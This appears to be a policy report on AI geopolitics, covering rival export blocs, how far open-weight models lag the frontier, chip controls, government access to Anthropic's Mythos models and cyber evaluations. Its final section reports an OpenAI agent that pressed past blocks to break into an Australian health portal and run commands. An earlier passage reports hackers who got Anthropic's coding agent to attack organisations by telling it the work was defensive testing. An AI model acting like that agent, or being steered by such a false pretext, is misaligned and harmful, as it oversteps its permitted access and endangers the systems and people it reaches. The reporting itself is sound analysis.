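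Indonesia was also a founding member of WAICO, but The National did not list it as a member of Pax Silica in June. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, wants it to belong to both and "choose the best system". If Washington insists on exclusivity, Indonesia has less to lose than Kazakhstan, because it would give up the prospect of joining Pax Silica rather than an existing membership. But under the November rule it needs American licences for advanced chips, as do Malaysia and Brazil, two other founding members of WAICO. BIS cited chip diversion as its reason, so the licence requirement may not be a penalty for joining WAICO.

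Saudi Arabia has bought from both sides and is on neither list. Humain, a Saudi AI company, launched a platform in September built on a Chinese company's open model, and the kingdom also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Before WAICO existed, DFRLab (2026), the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, counted Saudi Arabia among the partner states whose positions on AI governance align with China's. Its purchases have so far not tested the State Department's rule, which refers to initiatives and does not mention purchases. Extending the rule to purchases would also affect close allies such as Japan. A professor in Kyoto told Business Standard that Japan will not reject cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses.

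### Chinese grants and loans

China was financing AI abroad long before it founded WAICO. It has given official grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures that Business Standard attributes to AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya are among the largest recipients.

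AidData's own published database, *China's AI Exports Database (CAIED)*, is older and gives a lower number. It covers 155 projects in 65 countries between 2000 and 2017. Solomon (2023), in *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China's AI exports*, values them at nearly $4.5 billion, an average of about $29 million each. The data show that China regularly financed this kind of project, but they stop years before today's large language models, so they can't show how far its frontier models have spread.

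Receiving the money has not reliably led countries to join WAICO. Of the seven recipients named above, Zambia, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya are on SESEC's list of members, and Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh are not. DFRLab also sees weaknesses that could limit how long China's influence lasts, including worries about privacy, the export of surveillance technology and whether borrowers can repay their debts. But public opinion may be shifting in China's favor. Business Standard cites Pew Research Center findings that people in middle-income countries increasingly trust China on AI and its regulation.

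### Race language and safety rules

Governments that compete for partners can also compete by loosening their rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". One of his examples is a 2025 proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by American states. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but Congress did not enact the proposal. Abiri argues that when countries drop their safeguards for fear of each other, all become less safe.

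Abiri disputes the three assumptions on which the belief depends. The first is that extra speed produces a lasting lead, but he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation, but companies report that well-designed rules can make development smoother. The third is that being ahead makes a country more secure, but fewer rules make it easier for others to misuse the technology and harder for anyone to control it.

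His first reply is weaker than it looks. Chinese developers were still about seven months behind on most estimates in 2026. A leader can lose each advantage within months and still stay ahead by gaining new ones, and a government might think staying ahead was worth some risk. His second reply works well for rules such as incident reporting, which take little time. But it doesn't help the case for slowing down, because a rule meant to delay a dangerous model has to slow its developer. The third reply is the strongest, since weaker safeguards could increase the danger even for a country with a secure lead.

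Pax Silica gives his argument some support. The AI Opportunity Statement makes a preference for light regulation that began in Washington part of a common position for 35 countries. Signing it doesn't repeal any law, and so far the EU has refused to trade its rules for access. A Commission spokesman told Axios in July that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

Fear of China has also led to new restrictions. The June letter to Anthropic cited the risk that Chinese military intelligence would obtain the company's models, and it led to what Axios calls an ad hoc licensing regime. Talk of a race with China can therefore make a government stricter about who may use a model, even while it resists rules on how companies build one.

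### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Abiri cites, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans largely constructed the picture of China racing to superintelligence. Many of the best-known statements of it come from Americans. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. In 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI was asking for favourable policy at the time, so its warning is weak evidence of what Beijing intends.

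China's public offer to other countries also fits this view. In a brief whose research Google sponsored, the Hudson Institute contrasts an American aim of leading the world in AI with a Chinese commercial strategy that promises Southeast Asian partners immediate benefits. A government that put superintelligence first might be expected to keep its best chips and engineers at home and leave exports for later. But a government can pursue both, and it would have no reason to advertise a secret superintelligence programme.

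Chinese companies and officials clearly do compete at the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the threshold in China's own draft definition of a frontier model. Abiri cites research arguing that Beijing used its enforcement campaign against internet platforms to push large companies towards core technologies such as AI. The ministries that drafted export rules for the best Chinese models in October evidently think those models are worth keeping from some foreigners.

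This evidence shows that Chinese companies want to match the best American models and that their government encourages them. It doesn't show that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first, a claim that Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes. An American developer worried about losing customers has to respond to Kimi K3 whatever Beijing plans. A state's intentions matter much more for the strategic prize. Even so, Washington's belief that China is trying to reach superintelligence first may be enough to start a race, even if the belief is wrong, just as its overestimate of Soviet missiles started one in the late 1950s. China could then respond to American measures in ways that seemed to confirm the belief.

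### Better models or cheaper ones

So far, the contest for swing states seems to be speeding up deployment and price cuts much more than frontier development. Models already on sale can meet most of these countries' requests. Kazakhstan is getting data centres, Iran wants affordable access, and Japan is willing to use cheaper Chinese models where the risks are low. A Chinese developer can win such customers with a model a few months behind the frontier if it is cheaper or has open weights.

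Washington does not appear to rely on its best models to win partners, which supports this conclusion. It closed two of them to Europeans in the same month that the EU joined Pax Silica. It still gained 35 signatures on the AI Opportunity Statement, apparently because the governments that signed wanted chips, investment or American goodwill. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments will work with American suppliers where they can and "build around what we can't".

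The contest may still speed up frontier development indirectly. Foreign customers help pay for the next model, and a data centre in Kazakhstan could train models as well as run them if a frontier developer rented it. More minerals and electricity would also make it easier to expand computing power. But these effects would take time and depend on projects like the data centre valley being built.

Enforcing exclusivity could make frontier models matter more to countries choosing between the blocs. A country that can use American chips with a Chinese model, as Saudi Arabia does, has little reason to demand early access to either side's newest system. If it had to give up one side for years, it would want to know which models it could use and whether the supplier could withdraw them. A promise of early access would then matter more to it. Each producer state would therefore have more reason to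 press its developers to have something new to offer before the country chose.

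## How long exclusion keeps capability from others

The value of promised early access depends on how long it takes for someone else to offer an equally good model. In 2026 this took about three to eight months for general abilities and almost no time for a few tasks. An excluded country could use an equally good model after that delay, but most countries may never be able to build one.

### Using a model and building one

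A producer state can stop foreigners from using a model without making them less able to build one. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve Chinese companies, but those companies have kept releasing models that match American ones from a few months earlier. Chip controls, by contrast, make training harder, but a country subject to them can still use any hosted model if someone will sell it access.

A country without a frontier developer that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one as soon as one is good enough. To train its own, it would have to keep up with the cost of frontier training, which grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Downloading a model does not give the country the computing power or experience that went into training it.

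Even running the best open-weight models takes a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory. Holding them would take ten of Nvidia's Rubin R200 chips, or twenty of the Ascend 950DT chips that Huawei is preparing to sell, based on the memory sizes in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A small organisation would have to use a smaller model and wait longer for the same capability. In 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

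### Measuring the lag

Most estimates of the delay compare open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison is useful to excluded states because the best model they can be sure of keeping is an open-weight one.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far on the Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed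 model's.

The record on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so four months of progress would be about 4.7 points. But Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points (90 per cent interval 7 to 11). The generous rule explains most of the difference, since six months of progress would be 7 points. Converting months to points also assumes steady progress, while the record jumps whenever a company releases a better model. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so "four months" probably understates the gap.

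Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. These withheld models matter a great deal to a government that wants to know what the US government has, but little to an ordinary foreign company, which couldn't have bought them anyway.

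*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. According to the analysis, private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where the models may perform worse.

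In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It later tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June. This time it ran the weights on its own servers and checked its setup by reproducing two of the developer's published results. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

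The lag also varied widely between tests. On three sets of mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 came within three percentage points of every American model that CAISI tested. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as somewhere between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

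For some work there may be no lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). A foreign web design company that lost Fable 5 in June could have had an equally good replacement by the end of July.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Any single figure therefore depends partly on the date of measurement.

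By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Epoch AI's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the lag has not changed much in years. If this continues, excluded users will get each new ability some months late.

### The lag in cybersecurity

The dispute over Fable 5 centred on cybersecurity, where researchers have measured the lag separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute had found gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

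The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. The upper end comes from a simulated attack on a company's network, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so "four to seven months" understates how far V4 Pro lags. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

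The narrowing since 2025 may not last. Both Chinese models had caught up with closed models released in February 2026 or earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came later and brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so this does not prove that the gap has widened again.

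*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's launch, was the first joint British and American assessment of an open-weight model. It used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American models' average score on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

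| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average in the network. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found that Kimi K3 did better on a set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved none, but had no confirmed successes on a harder set.

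The institutes called their results preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than those for other models. Kimi K3 also made only ten attempts at the network, and a model that succeeded 30 per cent of the time would succeed at most once in about 15 per cent of such sets of ten. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the one complete attack shows only that Kimi K3 can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended system.

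The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. The public versions have these safeguards on, so the comparison is a better measure of what American developers and their vetted partners can do than of what an ordinary foreign subscriber lost in June. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### How capability crosses a partition

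Excluded users can run published weights themselves, and some get hosted access through a customer who resells it. Excluded developers can distil foreign models, which means training their own models on the outputs of foreign ones. They can also train on chips rented abroad or on chips that middlemen divert to them despite export controls. An order that closes a hosted model doesn't restrict access to published weights or chips, and it affects distillation only if it also stops resold access.

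People disagree most about distillation. American officials accused Moonshot of using it to build Kimi K3, and China's commerce ministry denied the accusation. Tom's Hardware writes that many people believe distillation explains much of China's recent progress, but that several leading Chinese labs reject this.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in an AI newsletter, has a simpler explanation for one of these labs, which is that Z.ai is very good at what it does. The first GLM model dates from 2021, so the company has had years to learn. Skill doesn't rule out distillation, and a good research team probably gets more out of another model's answers than a weak one would.

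The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits than expected from its general scores. A model trained on another model's answers can learn only what those answers contain, and American developers block many requests for attack code. But this gap is weak evidence that Moonshot distilled anything, because a company that put less effort into cybersecurity would get the same result.

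American developers have made distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers now hide more of the reasoning their models produce before answering. Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with these changes. It estimates that the gap, now three to six months, could grow to as much as nine, partly because of the November rule on renting chips.

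Raschka's figure of about three months came a week later, but it doesn't refute that forecast. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the chip rule took effect, and must have trained the model even earlier. If models released in 2027 fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether the distillation defences or the chip rule caused it, because they arrived within weeks of each other.

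### Whether chip controls slow China down

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory is what holds Chinese developers back. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but can't make up for missing ones. Its advantage in data is doubtful, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content and labs in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. The chip shortage also makes it harder for Chinese labs to hire researchers, because they have less freedom to try new ideas there.

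*China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, well above Parrack's estimate of nine times. Such estimates can easily miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or obtain through middlemen. 80,000 Hours also estimates that China's best models are about six and a half months behind America's, and argues that China could not keep up without American help.

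A gap of six months is surprisingly short if China has so little computing power. If the computing power needed for a frontier model grew 3.5-fold a year, the fastest rate that Woodward and Rogoyski give for costs, a country with one sixteenth of the leader's computing power would be about 2.2 years behind. For the lag to be only six months, the requirement would have to grow 256-fold a year, far faster than anyone claims. The lag is shorter partly because American computing power is split between several companies, which also use much of it to serve customers. The rest of the difference presumably comes from distillation, published research and the efficiency of Chinese engineers, which chip controls don't directly take away.

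There is some evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers down. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region now had more computing power than they could rent out. Existing services have until February to get a licence, so if the new rule caused the delays, some operators or tenants must have acted before they had to. A postponed release is also weak evidence of how good the model will be.

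Other evidence suggests that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to adapt. DeepSeek became known for getting more out of fewer chips, and it is now moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's. The move takes engineers away from other work, but it would leave the company less vulnerable to further American restrictions. The controls could therefore slow China for a few years and weaken American influence over it afterwards. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and some of the work on efficiency would have happened anyway, because efficient models are cheaper to run.

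How well Chinese chips can replace American ones depends on the task. Tom's Hardware lists peak low-precision speeds of 2,000 trillion operations per second for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and 35,000 to 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. On those figures, Huawei would need about 18 to 25 chips to match the peak speed of one Rubin chip. But the Rubin chip moves data to and from memory only about five times as fast, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model can answer users. Huawei's chips are therefore a better substitute for running models than for training them, a difference that a count of China's chip production would not show.

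Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, an older chip, are also an ambiguous sign of how far Chinese chips can replace American ones. A company that orders H200s evidently still prefers them to the chips it can buy at home. But orders could fall because Chinese chips had improved, because Washington had refused licences, or because Beijing had told companies to buy from Huawei. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips, with a lag no longer than before, would be better evidence.

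### If Beijing stopped the release of open weights

Chinese developers were still publishing the weights of their best models after the draft export rules appeared in October, but some have been more cautious. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish its safety work. Alibaba has kept the weights of its large Qwen 4 model private and sells only hosted access. Beijing could order the releases to stop, or the companies could gradually stop on their own.

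The open-weight models that excluded states already had would keep working but fall further behind the frontier. A user of Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in early December 2026. If no better open-weight model appeared, that user would be about fifteen months behind a year later.

If every Chinese open-weight model suddenly disappeared, American ones would limit the damage. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier on 3 December, two days after its release. Losing the Chinese models then would have roughly doubled the lag for everyone who relied on open weights, from three months to six. But Washington would be the only government deciding whether new open weights near the frontier came out at all. If it restricted them too, the lag would keep growing until a developer in another country caught up. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight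 models are a more capable fallback than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one.

Most foreigners could still use Chinese models, because the draft rules do not restrict hosted access. A hospital in Brazil might not notice any difference for years. But it would depend on Beijing's continued permission, and it might have to send patient data to a foreign company's computers.

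The effect on the Chinese developers is harder to predict. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Selling only hosted access might give them more revenue for chips and research, but the companies would lose some of the foreign users they had gained by publishing weights.

If every leading Chinese model stayed closed, foreign governments would also learn less about Chinese AI. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without Z.ai's involvement. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when the British and American institutes tested it, and they could run only some of their cyber tests. Limited assessments like the one of Kimi K3 would become normal, and American estimates of China's progress would rely more on guesswork.

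## What states without access are exposed to

Waiting a few months for a better model does little harm to a foreign company that uses AI to write adverts, but it can matter much more to a hospital or a power company, because a model that finds software flaws can help people either repair or exploit them. Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding these flaws, and the record of who got them and when shows how far behind even close allies of the United States can fall.

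### Who could use Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the first users were eleven large organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and about forty others responsible for critical systems. The National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, also had access. Britain's AI Security Institute published its own test results within a week, and a British minister said the institute had already acted on them.

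The European Union was in a much weaker position. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency learned something about how the model worked from those talks but could not test the model.

Anthropic wanted to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120, but in late April an administration official said the White House opposed this, both because of the risk of misuse and because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the model down for the federal government. Foreigners were therefore waiting partly because computing power was limited.

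In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Meanwhile, OpenAI had offered the Commission one of its own models (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). At the end of the month, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join its programme (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

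Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of these countries. Seven are in the EU, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America, but the list is incomplete.

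Ten days later the American order interrupted all this. When Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations, and ENISA was still waiting for access. ENISA was testing the model by 10 September, five months after the first announcement, but it did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Neither did the British institute, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

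ENISA received another American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, only about a week after its launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. A Commission spokesman told Axios in July that the EU already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model. The EU therefore lacked one company's best model for five months, a smaller loss than having no advanced model at all.

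### How much a head start is worth

Suppose that a model anyone can download is released L months after an equally good restricted model. A defender needs R months to find and repair the flaws in its systems that such a model can detect. If it has the restricted model from launch, attackers can exploit those flaws for only R − L months, or not at all if R is smaller than L. An excluded defender has to wait for the open model, as attackers do, so it is vulnerable for the full R months. A defender that gets access D months after the restricted model's launch, but before the open model appears, is vulnerable for R + D − L months, or not at all if that is negative.

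The British institute's estimates of how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity suggest an L of four to seven months. The following table uses an assumed repair time of six months.

| When the defender gets the restricted model | Months of vulnerability if L = 4 | Months of vulnerability if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2 | 0 |
| After two months, as Anthropic planned for its June partners | 4 | 1 |
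| After five months, like ENISA | 6 | 4 |
| Never | 6 | 6 |

If L is four months, ENISA's access came too late to help, because Europeans could have used an open model from August. If L is seven months, ENISA got access two months before an open model would have been available. L may be longer for Mythos than for earlier models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which would be 8 to 14 months after the April announcement. Companies that develop such models may also keep them closed.

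The table probably also overstates the strength of ENISA's position. ENISA advises and coordinates, but it does not run Europe's hospitals or power grids. Its tests protect them only if it shares its findings and their operators act on them. Some European companies among the June partners may have been better placed than the EU's own agency.

A head start helps a defender only up to the time its repairs take. A company that can repair everything in six weeks gains no more from seven months' notice than from two months'. An organisation that needs two years, perhaps because it has to replace an old system, would still be vulnerable for 17 months after a seven-month head start. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. Its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. For a slow public body, more engineers might help more than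 earlier access to the model.

### Where this reasoning fails

Most organisations use software that someone else maintains. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in Windows, a hospital in an excluded country gets the fix with its next update. Many of the partners that Anthropic added in June maintain code that organisations around the world rely on. Exclusion matters most for software that a country has written or set up itself, since no foreign partner is likely to check it.

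Countries that receive a shared software fix still have to install it. In October 2026, foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and Australian officials had to take several government websites down and patch them urgently, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, said the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. The drop is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing, but any country that installs updates slowly has reason to worry.

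Some attackers get into closed models without waiting for an open one, so defenders in excluded states start months behind them. A small group in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day of its launch, according to The Next Web. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent against about thirty organisations through ordinary commercial accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the hackers told the model it was doing defensive tests, and that it carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic.

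An agency on the approved list might itself carry out attacks. The NSA's work includes breaking into foreign computer systems. If it used Mythos for this, a government it targeted would have no time to prepare before the attacks began.

But defenders may not need Mythos for much of the work. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of vetted defenders, although it was worse than Mythos at finding flaws. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. Recognising a flaw that someone has already found is presumably easier than searching a whole operating system for one. Still, an excluded state could start some of its repairs with the models it has.

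### When a model disappears overnight

A state that comes to rely on a model and then loses access can also be worse off than if it had never had it. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the June order cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning, and that companies which had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers who bought access through large cloud platforms lost the models at the same time as everyone else, because the order bound Anthropic.

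Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, wrote that British researchers had been studying Fable 5, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. His post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, is weak evidence of what hospitals lost. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so no hospital could have come to depend on it much. Customers could presumably go back to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover.

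A similar order would do far more damage to people who had used a model for a year. Suppose a hospital needs three months to test a replacement before its doctors may use it. The hospital should wait if the original will be back after 18 days, as Fable 5 was, but start testing immediately if it will be unavailable for a year. In June, users could not know how long the closure would last.

They also had little hope of compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that companies had planned for a supplier failing, but not for the law requiring one to stop. The supplier could do nothing to fix the problem. Foreign customers got Fable 5 back when Anthropic and the US government reached terms. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

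Foreign companies were at no disadvantage to American ones until 26 June, when listed American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies in countries without access are less able to defend themselves and become less productive than competitors with access. They think small countries that sell digital services abroad could suffer as much from the lost business as from the weaker security.

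### Relying on someone else's tests

A government that can't examine a model has to judge how dangerous it is from what others say about it. CPO Magazine reports that in the spring of 2026, European banks were urged to increase their cybersecurity spending drastically because of models like Mythos, when no EU body could test Mythos. The banks had to judge how much spending was enough from the claims of a company with an interest in making its model look impressive. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", but he also thought the alarm was justified.

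The British results gave other governments a second opinion. The institute confirmed that Mythos Preview was a large advance but said it could not be certain that the model could attack well-defended systems. But a published report covers only the questions that the evaluators chose to study. The German government, for example, can't use it to learn what the model would find in Germany's own tax software.

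The June dispute over the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak was harder for outsiders to judge. A foreign government could run its own tests once the model was back on sale, but without access to the version with fewer safeguards, it had no good way to find out what the safeguards were blocking.

European law did not clearly give officials a right to examine Mythos. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, finds it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that was unavailable to Europeans but was used to hack systems in Europe. Under EU guidelines, a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market, but only if that use is essential to a product or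 service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

The Commission gained stronger powers on 2 August, when the Act's rules on the most capable models became enforceable. It said it would ask for access to models where necessary. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 within six weeks, but the Commission would not say whether the new powers had helped.

Britain got access earlier without such powers, which The Decoder attributes to the technical ability of Britain's institute. The institute has £100 million of public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before public launch. The EU's AI Office had over 125 staff, but rigid pay rules and slow hiring made it hard to recruit people from AI companies. The Commission and ENISA now plan a secure platform for testing advanced models, which should be ready by the end of 2026, according to Techzine's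 *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

If it is true that the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1, skill is evidently not enough to secure access to frontier models. An American company, the US government or both can end a foreign government's access by withholding the next release. Most poorer countries have never had such access, and would also need years to build an institute that could use it.

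### Accidents from abroad

On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 am Canberra time, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it was researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

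An OpenAI agent used a public form for requesting reports on an Australian government health portal to run its own instructions on the server, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

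The office of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email an inbox that the responsible agency keeps for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. Australia's deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman in early September, but Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI later said that he did not yet know about it.

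Australian officials called the direct effects minor. In September they also said the agents' visits to three other government sites looked normal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

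Lack of access did not cause this breach, since Australia is a close American ally and its organisations were among Anthropic's June partners. But the case shows that a model can reach a country's computers even if the country's citizens are barred from using it. The agent was internal to OpenAI and had not been offered to anybody, so an order about who may use a model would not have stopped it. Export controls regulate what foreigners receive, but protecting the Australians would have required regulating what an American company did with its own system.

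Access and good relations gave Australia influence afterwards. Albanese complained to Altman directly, and Kwon flew from the United States to answer questions. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because it was waiting for clearance of Australian data centres where it would be the main customer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies admitted they could currently decide for themselves whether to tell the authorities about such breaches.

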